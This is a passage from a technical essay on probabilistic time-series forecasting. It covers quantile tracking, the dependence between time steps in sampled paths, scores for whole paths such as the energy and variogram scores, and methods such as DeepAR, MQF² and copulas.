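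Exchangeability rarely holds in a time series. Errors grow at the start of the heating season and shrink in summer, so last month's errors can be a poor guide to next month's.

### Tracking quantiles online

Quantile tracking, a method from the literature on online conformal prediction, keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, start from the version for one quantile. It adds an offset $\theta_t$ to the network's forecast and updates it after each outcome:

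$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\mathbf 1\{y_t\le\hat q_t\}-\alpha\right),$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the forecast including the offset and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\eta=10$, an outcome above the forecast raises the offset by 9 and any other outcome lowers it by 1. The offset stops drifting only when outcomes exceed the forecast one time in ten. Averaging the updates over $T$ steps gives

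$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbf 1\{y_t\le\hat q_t\}-\alpha=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

If the network's errors are bounded, the offset is too, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even after a sudden change in demand.

Tracking several levels separately makes the quantiles cross. Suppose $\eta=10$, the 0.5-quantile is 100, the 0.6-quantile is 102 and the outcome is 101. The outcome exceeds the 0.5-quantile, which rises by 5 to 105. It falls below the 0.6-quantile, which drops by 4 to 98. Any outcome between two quantiles pushes them towards each other. On forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths at 23 levels, Ding and colleagues found crossings at 87% of time steps on average.

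Sorting the quantiles before publishing them restores the order but loses the guarantee, which applies to the unsorted values. Ding and colleagues' method, MultiQT, keeps a hidden set of offsets and publishes the ordered quantiles closest to the resulting forecasts. In the example, it publishes 101.5 for both levels. It updates the hidden offsets according to whether the outcome fell below the *published* quantiles. An outcome above 101.5 raises the hidden 0.5- and 0.6-quantiles by 5 and 6, and one below lowers them by 5 and 4. Either way, the 0.6-quantile rises by 1 relative to the 0.5-quantile, so the two gradually return to the correct order. The proof that MultiQT is calibrated in the long run relies on this property.

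The guarantee is very weak over realistic periods. For one quantile, with errors up to ten times the step size and a starting offset of zero, the coverage error after 100 weeks is at most 0.11. The corresponding bound for MultiQT with the 23 COVID-19 levels is above 100, which is uninformative because coverage error cannot exceed 1. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental, and it is encouraging. Ding and colleagues applied MultiQT to 15 teams' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. It reduced every team's average calibration error at every horizon, mostly to near zero, and left the quantile loss about the same or slightly lower. Results for 490 wind and solar sites in Texas were similar. The solar forecasts had been far too narrow, and widening them generally improved the quantile loss considerably.

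Long-run coverage is still an average, so a tracked quantile can reach its target coverage even if it is too low every December and too high every June. Feedback also arrives late at long horizons. A retailer who forecasts 52 weeks ahead has to wait a year for the first correction to the final week's forecast.

### Penalising width during training

Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, pursue sharpness directly. They train feed-forward networks with Gaussian heads to correct temperature forecasts at 122 European weather stations, and add a multiple of the interval width to the CRPS:

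$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+\lambda\,w(F).$$

The aim is to make the network predict a more accurate mean instead of a wide spread. Intervals became 8.2 to 12.5% narrower, CRPS did not get worse, and coverage fell only slightly.

The new loss is no longer proper, because it rewards a forecaster for understating the spread. If outcomes are standard normal and $w$ is the width of the 96% interval, a weight of only $\lambda=0.01$ moves the best standard deviation from 1 to 0.87. The interval then covers about 93% of outcomes, while the expected CRPS rises by just 0.5%. A reduction in width of the size that Baran and Mihalina report can therefore leave the CRPS almost unchanged even if the mean has not improved. Anyone who uses such a penalty has to check coverage separately.

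### Recurrent networks trained from scratch

The cancellation of errors and the limits of relabelling apply to any forecaster, including DeepAR and MQ-RNN. The explanation for a Gaussian head's underconfidence also carries over, because it depends on how maximum likelihood treats outliers. A Student-t or mixture likelihood should therefore help here as well.

The low calibration errors of the pretrained models are less likely to carry over to a network trained on a few dozen series, which can fit the noise in those series and then understate the error on new data. Training on millions of varied series reduces this risk. DeepAR's 75% coverage on the Erbil homes suggests this problem, although it is one result on a small dataset. A second DeepAR model for those homes, which also received weather data, did worse. The coverage of its 80% intervals fell from 78% one day ahead to 52% thirty days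 ahead, because the intervals did not widen as the uncertainty grew. Neupane suspects that much of the weather record is a copy of another year's, so the weather inputs may have made the forecasts worse.

Retailers with thousands of series can correct such errors more easily, because each forecast date gives them thousands of outcomes at every step. With 900 independent outcomes, the standard error of the observed coverage at the 0.9-quantile is one percentage point, which is precise enough for a separate map at each step. However, sales of different items rise and fall together, so the outcomes from one date are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and the retailer needs many dates. For an autoregressive network, relabelling corrects the quantiles of each week but leaves the sample paths unchanged, so a forecast computed from those paths, such as total demand over eight weeks, stays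 uncorrected.

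## Sampled paths or separate forecasts for each time step

The pinball loss and the CRPS score each time step separately, so they do not measure how the steps depend on each other. This dependence matters to a retailer who reorders every eight weeks, because total demand varies more when one strong week tends to follow another.

### Totals, peaks and ramps

Suppose demand in each of two weeks, measured from its mean, is standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8 between the weeks. The total has variance $1+1+2\times0.8=3.6$ and standard deviation 1.90. A forecaster who treats the weeks as independent gets a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The resulting 80% interval for the total runs from −1.81 to 1.81 and contains only 66% of outcomes, even though the forecast for each week is exactly right. Over eight weeks, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks, 0.64 between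 weeks two apart and so on, an 80% interval calculated the same way would contain only 44% of outcomes.

Peaks and ramps (sharp changes from one step to the next) also depend on the correlation:

| Two weeks, each standard normal | Correlation 0.8 | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Chance that at least one week exceeds its 0.9-quantile | 14% | 19% |
| Chance that both weeks do | 5.6% | 1% |
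| Chance of a rise of more than 1.5 between the weeks | 0.9% | 14% |

When values at different time steps are positively correlated, assuming independence makes totals look too predictable and changes between steps look too large. A power company that made this mistake would hold too much reserve for sudden rises in load and too little for a long spell of high load. Both errors reverse when the correlation is negative, as when customers stock up during a promotion and buy less afterwards.

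Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) proved in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that marginal forecasts are not enough to answer such questions. They compare two extreme cases with the same marginal forecasts. In the first, a high value at the first step always comes with an equally high value at the second, so the total in the example above would have a standard deviation of 2. In the other, a high value always comes with an equally low one, so the total would always be zero. Marginal forecasts do determine the expected total, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whatever the dependence between steps.

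Sample paths can always be reduced to marginal forecasts, but building paths from marginal forecasts requires an assumption about the dependence between time steps. The Chronos foundation model sampled paths. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, instead output quantiles for each step, and their developers report that this made them faster and more accurate.

### Dependence from feeding samples back

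DeepAR, SQF-RNN and IQN-RNN produce dependence between steps by feeding each sampled value back into the network. In the two-week example, the network would draw the first week's value $y_1$ from a standard normal distribution. For the second week, its head would output a mean of $0.8\,y_1$ and a standard deviation of 0.6. Both values then have variance 1, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, and their correlation is 0.8.

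Sampled paths can also be used to build a band that contains the whole future path with a stated probability. Separate 80% intervals for eight independent steps contain all eight outcomes only 17% of the time. Perez-Diaz and colleagues divide each path's distance from the centre at each step by the spread at that step, then record the path's largest value. If this value is below $c$ for 80% of the paths, a band extending $c$ times the spread on either side of the centre at each step contains 80% of the paths in full.

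Salinas and colleagues used the subset of 39,700 Amazon items to test whether modeling dependence between time steps improves DeepAR's forecasts. They plotted coverage at each quantile level for sales in a single week and for total sales over nine weeks. DeepAR was better calibrated overall than the earlier state-space model. They then shuffled the samples within each week, which kept each week's set of values the same but removed the dependence between weeks.

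The single-week plot did not change, because shuffling cannot affect the forecast for a single week. For nine-week totals, shuffling worsened calibration and raised the 0.9-risk, the normalised pinball loss at the 0.9-quantile, by 10%. If the totals were normal, a 10% rise would mean shuffling had made their spread about a third too small. An average correlation of only 0.15 between weeks would be enough to cause this, so even weak dependence matters when a user adds up many steps. The test shows that DeepAR's paths contain useful dependence, but not that it is as strong as in the real data.

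### Errors that grow along a path

An autoregressive network trains on true previous values but forecasts from its own samples. A small error in a sampled value can move the hidden state into a region that training never covered, and the network then makes its next forecast from that state.

Errors in a one-step model can also compound without any unfamiliar inputs, so a model that is well calibrated one step ahead can still get both the centre and the spread of distant forecasts wrong. Suppose each value of a series is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise with standard deviation 0.6, but the network has learned a factor of 0.7. If it fits its noise to its one-step errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.61, its 80% intervals for the next step contain 80% of outcomes. Far into the future, its paths have a standard deviation of 0.85 instead of the correct 1, and its 80% intervals contain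 only about 72% of outcomes. If it had learned 0.9, its distant intervals would be too wide.

Salinas and colleagues discussed the mismatch between training and forecasting, which Samy Bengio and colleagues had described in 2015. The mismatch causes severe problems in language processing, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in forecasting. They also tried scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues' remedy, which replaces some of the true inputs during training with the network's own samples. In preliminary experiments it slowed training and did not significantly improve accuracy. They published no numbers from these experiments, so it is hard to know how small an effect they could have detected.

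Scheduled sampling also has a flaw that could explain the result. Suppose an item sold 50 units one week, but training replaces this value with a sample of 80. The network must then predict the next week's real sales, which followed a week of 50, so the sample gives no information about them. The more often this happens, the less the network learns to rely on the previous value, and the weaker the dependence between time steps in its sample paths.

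Kan and colleagues later found signs that DeepAR's errors grow as it forecasts further ahead. On hourly electricity data, they compared it with MQ-CNN, which forecasts all steps directly. DeepAR's quantile loss was much lower ten hours ahead (0.059 against 0.117) but higher twenty hours ahead (0.089 against 0.062). The two forecasts fall at different hours of the day, so part of the change may be because demand is harder to predict at some hours. On the traffic data, DeepAR stayed close to the best model even at twenty hours.

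### Feeding back whole blocks

Many pretrained models forecast a block of steps at once and feed the forecast back in as input only when the user wants a longer horizon. Adler and colleagues tested how this affects calibration by forecasting 256 steps with blocks of different lengths. They used four of the six datasets from their calibration study, because the other two had too little data.

The simplest method feeds back only the median, which discards the uncertainty of the first block. Adler and colleagues compared two methods that try to preserve it:

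- Branching, used by Moirai 2.0, makes one copy of the history for each of nine quantile levels and extends each copy with the forecasts at that level. The model forecasts the next block from all nine copies, which gives 81 values for each step, and reduces them to nine quantiles again.
- Trajectory sampling, used by the Toto model, draws a random value for each step of the block and feeds those values back. Adler and colleagues repeated this for 100 separate paths.

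All the models that fed forecasts back were overconfident, and more so with shorter blocks. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell inside the models' intervals was often more than 15 percentage points below the stated level. Trajectory sampling was generally better calibrated than branching at the same block length, but it runs the model 100 times per block instead of nine.

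Much of branching's overconfidence may come from leaving out the tails of each block's distribution. Suppose a series changes over each block by a standard normal amount, independently of the past, and the model forecasts this perfectly. After two blocks, the correct 0.9-quantile is 1.81. The nine branches, at levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, leave out the tails of the first block, and each branch's nine forecasts leave out the tails of the second. The 0.9-quantile of the resulting 81 values is only 1.37, so the 80% interval contains 67% of outcomes. Shorter blocks require more rounds of branching, each of which leaves out the tails again.

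Adler and colleagues give two other reasons why feedback causes problems. Errors compound from block to block, and faster when the blocks are short. The models also treat the steps within a block as independent, so a sampled block is more jagged than any real history, and the next forecast starts from this unrealistic input. The second problem should grow with block length, but longer blocks gave better calibration, so compounding errors probably matter more.

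TiRex and the transformer YingLong forecast all 256 steps without feeding any forecast back into the model. They tended to be better calibrated than the models with feedback, with no significant over- or underconfidence, and needed far less computation. This is good evidence for forecasting each step directly when the horizon is long, but weaker evidence against DeepAR, which trains its head to predict one step from the one before and never samples a block of independent values. The experiment also measured only marginal calibration, so it does not show whether any of these models could forecast a total over several steps.

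### Scores for whole paths

Training or testing a model on dependence requires a score for the whole path. The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute differences with distances:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert^\beta,$$

where $y$ is the observed path and $X$ and $X'$ are independent sample paths from the forecast. It is strictly proper for $\beta$ between 0 and 2, as long as the expected distances are finite. With $\beta=1$ and a horizon of one step, it is the CRPS.

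Another option is the variogram score, which compares the typical size of differences between steps with the observed differences:

$$\mathrm{VS}(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}\left(|y_i-y_j|^{1/2}-\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^{1/2}\right)^2.$$

The variogram score ignores the overall level of the forecasts, so adding 10 units to every value on every path leaves the score unchanged. It should therefore be used with the CRPS or another score that is sensitive to the level.

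For the two weeks with correlation 0.8, the expected scores of the correct forecast and of one that assumes independence are:

| Score | Correct forecast | Independent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of each week | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Energy score, $\beta=1$ | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| Variogram score, counting the pair once | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Log score of the pair | 2.33 | 2.84 |

Assuming independence makes the energy score only 3% worse, even though the forecast's interval for the total is badly wrong. The variogram score more than doubles. A much better forecast of the dependence can therefore improve the energy score only slightly, and sampling noise can easily hide that small gain.

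### One quantile function for the whole path

Kan and colleagues' MQF² (Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster) combines direct forecasting with dependence between time steps. It uses the same kind of recurrent encoder as DeepAR, but its output head generates the whole path at once. The head turns a vector of $H$ random numbers into a path of $H$ values, whereas an ordinary quantile function turns one uniform random number into one value.

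Many such functions would produce the right distribution of paths, so Kan and colleagues needed a rule that picks out one of them. In one dimension, a quantile function never decreases, which makes it the slope of a convex function. They carry this over to many dimensions by requiring the head to be the gradient of a convex function $G$:

$$q(\alpha\mid h)=\nabla_\alpha G(\alpha,h),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\alpha$ is the random vector. The gradient of a convex function satisfies

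$$\left(q(\alpha\mid h)-q(\alpha'\mid h)\right)^\top(\alpha-\alpha')\ge0,$$

which for a single step means that quantiles cannot cross. The network that computes $G$ is convex in $\alpha$ because the weights that connect its successive convex layers are non-negative and its activation functions are convex and never decrease. It need not be convex in $h$, so the forecast can depend on the past in any way.

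The two-week example shows how this creates dependence without feedback. In practice Kan and colleagues draw the random vector from a standard normal distribution instead of a uniform one. Write its two components as $z_1$ and $z_2$, and take the convex function

$$G(z)=0.447\,(z_1^2+z_2^2)+0.447\,z_1z_2.$$

Its gradient gives the two weeks as

$$y_1=0.894\,z_1+0.447\,z_2,\qquad y_2=0.447\,z_1+0.894\,z_2.$$

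Each week has variance 1, and the two weeks have a correlation of 0.8 because each uses both random numbers. A trained network can produce far more complicated shapes than this linear one.

Kan and colleagues train the head in one of two ways. The first draws 50 paths for each training window and minimises the energy score. The second minimises the log score, and the network learns the map in reverse, from an observed path to a standard normal vector. The density of the observed path is then the normal density at that vector, multiplied by a determinant that accounts for how much the map stretches or compresses space. To generate a forecast, the program has to invert this map by solving a convex minimisation problem for each path.

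They compared both versions with DeepAR and MQ-CNN on five datasets, with three training runs each. The table gives scores relative to DeepAR's, so values below 1 are improvements. The total is the sum over the full horizon.

| Dataset | CRPS of total, MQ-CNN | CRPS of total, MQF² (energy) | CRPS of total, MQF² (likelihood) | Energy score, MQ-CNN | Energy score, MQF² (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
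| Electricity | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Traffic | 3.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| M4 daily | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| M4 monthly | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| M4 yearly | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

When trained on the energy score, MQF² forecast totals much better than DeepAR on two datasets, somewhat better on traffic and about equally well on the other two. Its marginal forecasts were also competitive. On electricity, even MQ-CNN, which treats the hours as independent, forecast the total better than DeepAR. The accuracy of a total forecast depends on the accuracy at each step as well as on the modelled dependence between steps, and DeepAR's forecasts for later steps were poor on that dataset.

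The size of the advantage is uncertain. On the M4 daily data, DeepAR's score for totals had a standard deviation across the three runs equal to 30% of its mean. Kan and colleagues trained MQF² for 300 epochs and the other models for 100, because MQF² took longer to converge. They also tuned MQF²'s settings on the electricity data but left the other models at their defaults.

A test on simulated data isolates the dependence between steps better. Kan and colleagues drew 500 series of 24 values from a process with a known, complicated correlation between steps, then computed the correlations in 200 paths from each trained model. MQ-CNN's paths had almost no correlation between steps. DeepAR's reproduced the known correlation reasonably well, and MQF²'s came closest to it.

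MQF² lacks some things that DeepAR provides. The components of its random vector do not correspond to the quantile levels of separate weeks, so a planner has to sample even to get the 0.9-quantile of next week's demand. Once the first week's value is known, DeepAR can continue from it, but MQF² has no direct way to update the rest of the path. Kan and colleagues left count data, which include most retail sales, to future work.

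### Adding dependence to separate forecasts

A user of a model such as TiRex can also keep its marginal forecasts and add dependence afterwards with a copula, a joint distribution for the quantile levels at different steps. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, draw a vector of normal variables $z_1,\dots,z_H$ in which steps $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$. They convert each $z_k$ to a level with the normal distribution function and look up the forecast quantile at that level:

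$$y_{T+k}=Q_k\left(\Phi(z_k)\right).$$

Only the dependence between the quantile levels is Gaussian, and the marginal forecast at each time step keeps its own shape. The parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history. All the paths come from a single run of the network.

Baron and colleagues compared this copula method with feeding back one sampled value at a time, using TiRex and two transformers on series from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism collections. The copula paths had comparable or better variogram scores. With TiRex, the copula method was 72 times as fast on daily M4 series. It also often had a lower CRPS, especially at long horizons. A copula does not change the marginal forecasts, so the lower CRPS means that the models' direct forecasts were better than their iterated ones. Unlike DeepAR, the three models were not trained to forecast one value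 at a time, so these results do not show that DeepAR would do better without feedback.

In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) reversed the DeepAR shuffling test to measure the contribution of dependence alone. They took forecasts from TiRex-2, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 on 14 fev-bench tasks, fixed the sampled values at every step, and changed only which values appeared together on a path. Compared with random pairing, a copula like Baron and colleagues' improved the variogram score between time steps by 22% with 100 paths. It improved the energy score by 2.7%, about as little as the two-week example suggests.

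Copying the order of past values worked nearly as well, improving the variogram score by 20%. This method, which meteorologists call the Schaake shuffle, uses stretches of the series' history as templates. If a template has the third-highest value among the templates at some step, its path receives the third-highest forecast sample for that step. Even a fixed high value of $\rho$ for all series gave much of the benefit, so users of separate forecasts have little reason to assume independence.

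A correlation from the history is only a rough guide, though, because the paths need to reflect the dependence between forecast *errors*. In a random walk, neighbouring values have a correlation close to 1, but the errors one and two steps ahead have a correlation of only 0.71. In a series with a strong daily cycle and unpredictable noise, neighbouring values are highly correlated, but the errors may be independent. The copula would then make the forecast of a total too wide. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their gains do not prove the paths have the right dependence, and they did not test whether the paths lead to better decisions.

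### Correlated errors in autoregressive networks

DeepAR's training assumes that once the hidden state accounts for the past, the remaining errors are independent. But *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that DeepAR's errors at successive steps were correlated on hourly M4 series. A missing covariate can cause this. If a heatwave raises electricity use for several days and the network has no temperature data, it may forecast too low on each of those days.

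Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, extended that paper's remedy from single series to many series at once. They add a correlation matrix for the errors of the last $D$ steps,

$$C_t=\sum_mw_{m,t}K_m,\qquad (K_m)_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{l_m^2}\right),$$

where each $l_m$ sets how quickly correlation fades with time. One of the matrices $K_m$ is replaced by the identity, which stands for independent errors. A small network computes the weights $w_{m,t}$ from the hidden state, and training maximises the joint likelihood of all $D$ steps.

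When forecasting, the model uses its recent errors to correct the next step. If successive errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the last forecast was 10 units too low, the model raises the next one by 5 units and reduces its variance by 25%. Further along the path, it uses sampled errors in the same way.

Zheng and Sun tested this on nine datasets with a transformer and with GPVar, a recurrent network that extends DeepAR to many series. The CRPS improved by an average of 13.8% for GPVar and 6.9% for the transformer. GPVar improved on eight datasets, with the largest gain, 57%, on Wikipedia page views, but its score on exchange rates worsened by 72%. The transformer's scores worsened on electricity and traffic. These scores are for the sum across all series at each time step, so they do not directly measure forecasts of a total over time. On data with strong cycles, such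 as traffic, the benefit tended to be smaller for time steps further ahead.

### Generators trained on proper scores

A generative network takes the history and some random numbers and outputs a possible future. It has no explicit density, so developers cannot train it by maximum likelihood. They often train it against a second network that learns to distinguish generated futures from real ones. The generator may end up producing only a few of the plausible futures, which makes the forecast overconfident.

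Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, drop the second network and train on a scoring rule instead. They add up the scores of successive forecasts, each made from the data available at the time:

$$\sum_tS\left(P_t,\,y_{t+1}\right),$$

where $P_t$ is the forecast made at time $t$ for the next observation. They prove that minimising this sum is consistent under suitable conditions, and they tested it on two chaotic systems and on global weather data. On the weather data it represented uncertainty better than adversarial training did, with little tuning.

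The dependence a generator learns this way is limited to the values each score covers together. For the weather data, Pacchiardi and colleagues used scores designed for spatial fields, so training could correct errors in how different places vary together. To correct the same kind of error across successive weeks, a retailer could have the generator produce all the weeks at once and train it on the energy score of the whole path, as Kan and colleagues do with MQF².
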